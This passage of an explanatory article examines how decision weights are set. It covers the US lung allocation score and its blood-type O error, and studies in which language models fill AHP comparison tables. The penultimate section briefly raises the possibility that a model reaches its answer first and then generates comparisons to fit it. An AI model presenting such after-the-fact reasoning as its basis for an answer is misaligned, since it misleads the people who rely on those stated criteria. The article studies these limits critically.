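| Biology that makes a match harder, such as blood type | 5% | 18% | 15% |
| Having once donated an organ | None | 11% | 5% |
| Distance and travel | 81% | 10% | 10% |

The groups disagreed sharply on some factors. Staff at organ recovery organisations ranked past organ donation first, while every other group ranked it last or second to last. Only the transplant hospital professionals ranked urgency first. These weights express preferences, so somebody had to decide how much each group's preferences should count.

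However, judging how a weight will affect patients requires a prediction. People who want children to have good access to donor lungs don't have a particular number of points in mind. According to Miller and Alcorn, simulated transplant rates for children were sometimes low when the weight for being a child was under 10%, and hardly changed above 20%. The committee chose 20%, close to the survey's figure.

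Valapour, Lehr and colleagues (2022), in *Expected effect of the lung Composite Allocation Score system*, simulated two years of allocation. In the simulation, 435 patients died while waiting under the old rules, compared with 260 under the committee's eventual choice, which weighted urgency and survival after the transplant equally. Giving urgency twice the weight would have cut deaths to 231, but the committee preferred equal weights because they gave the best combined survival before and after transplants.

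The committee cut the weight for past donors below the survey's level partly because such patients are extremely rare and a higher weight would leave less for other factors. This reason is less convincing than its others, because if all the other weights shrink in proportion, the order of everyone who has never donated an organ stays the same. The weight matters only when a past donor is on the list, so the committee had to decide how far that person should move up.

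The 81% weight for distance comes from comparing a patient at the donor's hospital with one 4,415 nautical miles away, which may be too far for a transplant. Alcorn notes that distance was still the most important factor over a more realistic range, but its weight was far below 81%.

The new weights then changed the distances. The median distance between the donor's hospital and the transplant centre rose from 193 nautical miles before the new system to 379 and later 417, according to *Lung Transplants for Blood Type O Increase*, a report from HRSA, the government agency that oversees organ allocation. An automated system can therefore cause the drift that makes its weights out of date.

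### An error that no single case revealed

People with blood type O can receive lungs only from type O donors, but type O lungs can go to anyone. The old rules protected type O patients by generally offering lungs first to patients with the donor's blood type. The new system dropped that priority (OPTN, 2023) and instead gave patients points based on their blood type.

Blood type had a weight of 5%, so it could in principle add 5 points. But type O patients received only 0.455 points, according to *Impact of the lung allocation system score modification by blood type* (Lyden, Valapour and colleagues, 2025). No blood type came near the top of the scale, so the factor had less than a tenth of the influence its weight suggested.

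The committee had expected type O patients to benefit. In the simulation by Valapour and colleagues, the transplant rate for these patients rose from 1.54 per patient-year to between 1.84 and 1.93, but the simulation mistakenly let them receive lungs from donors of any blood type. In the first three months of the real system, transplants for type O patients fell from 308 to 276, while those for every other blood type rose.

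No single offer would have looked wrong, because each went to a compatible patient with a high score. The error was visible only in the totals, where it was easy to miss because a fall of 32 could be chance. The gap between the result and the prediction was clearer. In the simulation, the share of lungs going to type O patients rose from 45.6% to about 51%, or roughly 345 transplants if the total had stayed the same. Monitoring therefore works better if the analyst records the intended result for each group before the launch.

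OPTN found the cause in July 2023. Its board approved new points on 22 September (OPTN, *Modify Lung Allocation by Blood Type*, 2023), and they took effect five days later. Type O patients now get the full 5 points. Lyden and colleagues found that the transplant rate for type O patients then rose by 29%, after adjusting for differences between the patients. They estimate that if the new points had applied from the start, about 58 more type O patients would have received lungs in the first six and a half months, and the number of type A and B recipients would have been lower by about the same amount. Total deaths on the waiting list would have been about the same.

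Adjusting people's weights with data improves them only if the data are right. The survey was not at fault here. Its respondents gave the biological factors a combined 18%, and the committee chose 5% for blood type partly because simulations suggested that this would even out access the most.

Because the points were explicit, OPTN could easily correct the error by changing three numbers and leaving the rest of the score alone. *A comprehensive simulation framework for evaluating U.S. lung allocation policies* (Shin, Tunc and colleagues, 2026) describes other weaknesses that remain. Patients expected to survive at least a year without a transplant get less than 10% of the urgency points, while those with only days to live get all of them. The simulator used to develop the policy was last updated in 2015. Shin and colleagues recommend monitoring outcomes and recalibrating the score periodically.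 This would be a change from past practice, since *Inconsistent values and algorithmic fairness* describes the risk scores used for organ allocation as largely static and hard to update.

### Fixed, learned and mixed weights

Fixed expert weights need no record of outcomes, and anyone can read them, but any error in them remains until somebody corrects it. If the weights are meant to be predictive, the software can instead learn them from events. This can correct an expert's mistake, but it takes many events, and the record may be misleading. For instance, if the council has reinforced its steepest slopes, a model that learns from the record will give steepness too little weight.

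The weights that Stewart and colleagues inferred from past decisions reproduce the old lung allocation rules, including the emphasis on distance that the new policy was meant to reduce. They gave the committee a useful baseline, but they could not show how lungs ought to be allocated.

A mixed approach starts from the experts' weights and moves towards the learned ones as data accumulate. A simple version is

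weight = (n₀ × expert weight + n × learned weight) / (n₀ + n),

where n is the number of recorded landslides and n₀ is the number of landslides that the experts' judgement is worth. Suppose the geologists give rainfall a weight of 0.258, the records suggest 0.45 and n₀ is 50. After 50 landslides the weight is 0.354, and after 200 it is 0.412. A larger n₀ gives more protection against one unusual season but corrects the experts' errors more slowly. The analyst can compare several values on landslides that played no part in setting the weights.

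This formula makes no sense for preference weights, because no amount of transplant data can prove a preference wrong. But data can show that a weight of 10% gives children less access than people wanted, and people can then choose a different weight.

AHP's arithmetic can also be used without experts' opinions. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Transforming User-Defined Criteria into Explainable Indicators with an Integrated LLM-AHP System*, do this for texts such as product reviews. They split the reviews into two groups by an outside signal, such as whether a review has many or few helpful votes. A language model scores every review on each criterion from 1 to 5. For each criterion, they measure how far the two groups' scores differ, on a scale from 0 for identical scores to 1 for no overlap. They turn the differences between these measurements into pairwise ratios, then use AHP to calculate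 weights from the ratios.

Bang and colleagues prefer this method to regression because language models tend to give middling scores, which can distort regression weights. The resulting table is consistent by construction, so its consistency ratio (CR) is uninformative. The method also measures each criterion separately, so if "detailed" and "specific" get almost the same scores, both receive full credit for the same information. Regression partly avoids this problem.

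### Panels made from one language model

Several studies replace the experts with a language model, often by telling one model to answer as several different people. In *Automating Cybersecurity Decision‑Making with AI and the Analytic Hierarchy Process* (2025), seven GPT-4 personas compared defences against attacks that trick a company's employees. Staff training received the highest weight, 0.277, followed by intrusion detection at 0.224. The combined answers had a consistency ratio (CR) of 0.016.

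The study concludes that such personas can emulate expert judgement at a much lower cost. But the evidence in its abstract is the low CR and a stable ranking, and neither compares the personas with human experts or with what happened to any company. A CR of 0.016 does suggest that the answers weren't random, since seven people answering at random would average about 0.11 as a group. It doesn't show that GPT-4 knows which defences work. (OpenAI has replaced GPT-4 with several newer generations, and nobody can assume that they would give the same weights.)

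Agreement among the personas would add little evidence, because they share the same training. If their errors had a correlation of 0.9, which is only a guess, the seven personas would provide about as much information as 1.1 independent experts. Telling a model to answer as a nurse and then as an accountant may change what it emphasises, but it doesn't give it a nurse's experience.

In *LLM-Assisted AHP for Explainable Cyber Range Evaluation*, Kampourakis, Kavallieratos and colleagues (2025) asked a newer system, ChatGPT 5 in "deep research" mode, to simulate four specialists weighting ten criteria for cyber ranges. These are simulated networks where people practise defending against attacks. The consistency ratio was 0.069, but the prompt had told the model to check that it was below 0.10.

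Realism got a weight of 0.317, security 0.254 and cost 0.016. Kampourakis and colleagues then used the weights to compare two ranges, and report totals out of 5 of 3.28 for PowerCyber and 2.65 for ENIGMA, although their published scores and weights give PowerCyber 3.09. PowerCyber's lead depends on the simulated panel's weights. With equal weights, ENIGMA would win by 2.9 to 2.4. It would also win if the combined weight of realism and security fell from 0.57 to below about 0.45, with the other weights raised in proportion.

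Kampourakis and colleagues call the weights illustrative until human experts have checked them, and note that adding other roles, such as policy analysts, would probably change the weights.

### How close do the models come to human weights?

In *Large language models as virtual experts*, Memduhoğlu, Fulman and colleagues (2026) compared the weights that six language models and ten regional experts gave to 14 criteria for choosing solar power sites. The criteria covered the solar resource, terrain, environment and access to infrastructure. With the best set-up, the correlation between the models' weights and the experts' consensus was 0.838, which is close to the usual agreement between experts. Asking a model to act as a panel of experts worked better than asking it to reason step by step or giving it little context.

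This is a much better test than consistency, but highly correlated weights can still lead to different decisions. Suppose a model gave the hospice group's three criteria weights of 0.40, 0.32 and 0.28. These correlate above 0.99 with the group's own weights of 0.637, 0.258 and 0.105, because the order and the relative gaps are nearly the same. Yet the model's weights would put Y first in the original example, by 0.524 to 0.476, while the group's weights put X first. Researchers should therefore also report whether the preferred sites change.

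The 0.838 figure is also for the best set-up. An analyst without human weights for comparison wouldn't know which set-up to choose, and might do worse.

The models tended to give too little weight to terrain and too much to infrastructure. An analyst could correct for this bias in similar studies, but would need some human weights to estimate the correction. Some models' weights were also much less stable than others' when the models were asked again. Memduhoğlu and colleagues see the method as a way to study how models decide, not as a replacement for experts in important energy decisions.

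Even perfect agreement would show only that the models can reproduce the ten experts' judgements. If the experts were wrong about which sites produce the most electricity, the models would be wrong too.

### Do the models reach better decisions?

Three studies compared language models' AHP results with ratings or correct answers. *Doc2AHP* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that groups passages from a set of documents by topic and turns the groups into a hierarchy of criteria. Several copies of a model compare the criteria, and the system takes the geometric mean of their answers. A "leader" copy can add rules, such as requiring safety to count at least three times as much as cost. The system then adjusts the weights to fit the answers and the rules.

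Wu and colleagues used GPT-5.2 (also no longer the newest version) to rank films, hotels and beers in six tasks with 20 options each. They scored the rankings against real ratings, where a score of 1 means the best options are at the top in the right order. Doc2AHP had the best score for the top five places in five of the six tasks. The table shows the results for family hotels, with the average CRs from a separate test on the same documents.

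| Method | Average CR | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|
| One model working alone | 0.043 | 0.950 |
| Several copies debating | 0.011 | 0.912 |
| Doc2AHP | 0.033 | 0.974 |

The method with the lowest CR produced the worst ranking, although this was only one task. Wu and colleagues also got a lower average CR when they ran Doc2AHP with Llama 3.1 8B (0.014) than with GPT-5.2, a much larger and newer model. The software forces any model's answers into a consistent form, so the CR can't be used to tell which model has better judgement.

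Doc2AHP's lead is also uncertain. It scored 0.974 for family hotels in the main test and 0.993 in a second one, a difference about as large as its usual lead over the two alternatives, which also used AHP with language models. We can't tell how much the weights contributed, because the model also chose the criteria and scored the options, and there was no comparison with equal weights.

In *Integrating the Analytic Hierarchy Process with Large Language Models*, Han, Benamara and Zaraté (2026) tested four small or older models on legal questions with known answers, such as whether a judge may ethically do something. All four models have successors. Each model answered directly, with AHP instructions in a single prompt, or through AHP in three separate steps.

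| Model | Correct without AHP | AHP in one prompt | AHP in three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 68.3% | 66.7% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 68.3% | 53.3% | 43.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.7% | 63.3% | 66.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 73.3% | 78.3% | 70.0% |

AHP lowered accuracy in seven of the eight comparisons. GPT-4o-mini did best, with 81.7% accuracy, when a coordinating program created specialised agents for each problem, but the same arrangement lowered Qwen2.5's accuracy to 65.0%. With only 60 questions, the rise from 73.3% to 81.7% means five more correct answers.

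Han and colleagues also had law students work through such questions with AHP. GPT-4o-mini's decisions matched the students' 80.0% of the time with the single prompt, but only 69.3% with the specialised agents, the version that got the most answers right. The sets of questions differed slightly, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that closer agreement with people does not always mean more correct answers. Having criteria similar to the students' did not guarantee accuracy either. Another language model judged that GPT-4o-mini's criteria were most often closest to the students' when it worked in three steps, which was its least accurate version in the table.

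The largest test is in *Structured Multi-Criteria Evaluation of Large Language Models with Fuzzy Analytic Hierarchy Process* (He, Smirnov and colleagues, 2026). Models had to pick the better answer in each of 620 pairs, mostly on mathematics, reasoning, programming and academic subjects, where the right choice was known. They either scored the answers directly or first weighted several criteria with AHP. The table shows direct scoring and a mixture of the two methods, with scores from 1 to 10.

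| Model | Direct scoring | Mixture of direct scoring and AHP |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 69.8% | 77.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 75.8% | 82.1% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 82.7% | 84.1% |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 87.4% | 87.2% |

The weaker models gained most, and the strongest gained nothing. AHP may make a weak model cover points that a strong one covers anyway. Some of the gain may also come from averaging two judgements, since the study didn't compare the mixture with the average of two direct scores. But AHP alone also helped the weakest model, whose accuracy rose to 75.4% with a version that allows for uncertainty in each comparison.

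If this pattern holds, the strongest current models will gain little accuracy from AHP. AHP could still be useful for showing people the criteria and weights a model gives for its answer, though the model may have produced the answer first and then generated comparisons to fit it.

### What language models are good for

The most obvious advantage of using a language model is lower cost. A panel of ten geologists needs travel, meetings and many hours of skilled work, while a model can fill in a comparison table in minutes. An analyst could use it to draft a hierarchy before the experts meet, or to check whether the weights affect the decision enough to justify a panel.

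Models are also useful for testing the questionnaire. Asking about all 45 pairs of ten criteria in both orders, with two wordings and 20 repetitions, takes 3,600 questions, too many for a human panel. If the model's weight for safety jumps when the question mentions deaths instead of survivors, the analyst has a good reason to test that wording on people. The result doesn't show how much people's answers would change, because wording may affect them differently.

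Fatigue doesn't limit how many calibration questions a model can answer, either. For predictive weights, an analyst could ask it to compare hundreds of slopes in valleys that have landslide records. Some of those records may have been in its training data, so the fairest test uses landslides that happened after its training ended.

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, and the company that provides it may change or withdraw it. Reproducing the weights requires the exact model version, prompt and settings.

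None of this gives a model the authority to supply preference weights. A model may predict fairly well what lung patients would say, but if the patients disagree with the prediction, their answer takes precedence. A simulated panel could also hide conflicts like the one between groups in the lung survey.

### Checks for each use

Whether people or a model made the comparisons, the analyst should keep a log of every answer, with its date, the exact wording and order of the questions, and the range of each criterion. For a model, the log should also include the version and the prompt. If rainfall later goes beyond its old range, the analyst can use the log to find which answers depended on that range.

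Weights used for prediction need to be checked against outcomes. The council could run equal weights alongside the geologists' weights, without using them to close roads, and compare both with the landslides that occur. If equal weights do as well after several seasons, the geologists' weights aren't improving the predictions. The council should also record slides on slopes with low scores, since these are the best sign of a missing criterion. Weights from a language model should go through the same trial before they are used to control a barrier, and again whenever the model changes.

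For preference weights, the analyst should set a date to ask people again, and ask sooner if the range changes a lot. The respondents to the 2020 lung survey made their comparisons before the median distance doubled. They might still give distance and travel a weight of 10%, but the analyst would have to ask them again to find out.

Human review is most useful near a switching point. The council could run two plausible sets of weights and send a slope to an engineer whenever only one set would close the road. A slope that scores 0.4 on steepness, 0.9 on rainfall and 0.6 on rock type gets 0.55 overall with the geologists' weights, below the limit of 0.6, but 0.74 with the rival weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. An engineer should look at that slope before the next storm. Lungs don't last long enough outside the body for a committee to debate every close ranking, so the lung system relies on a review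 board that considers exceptions for individual patients.
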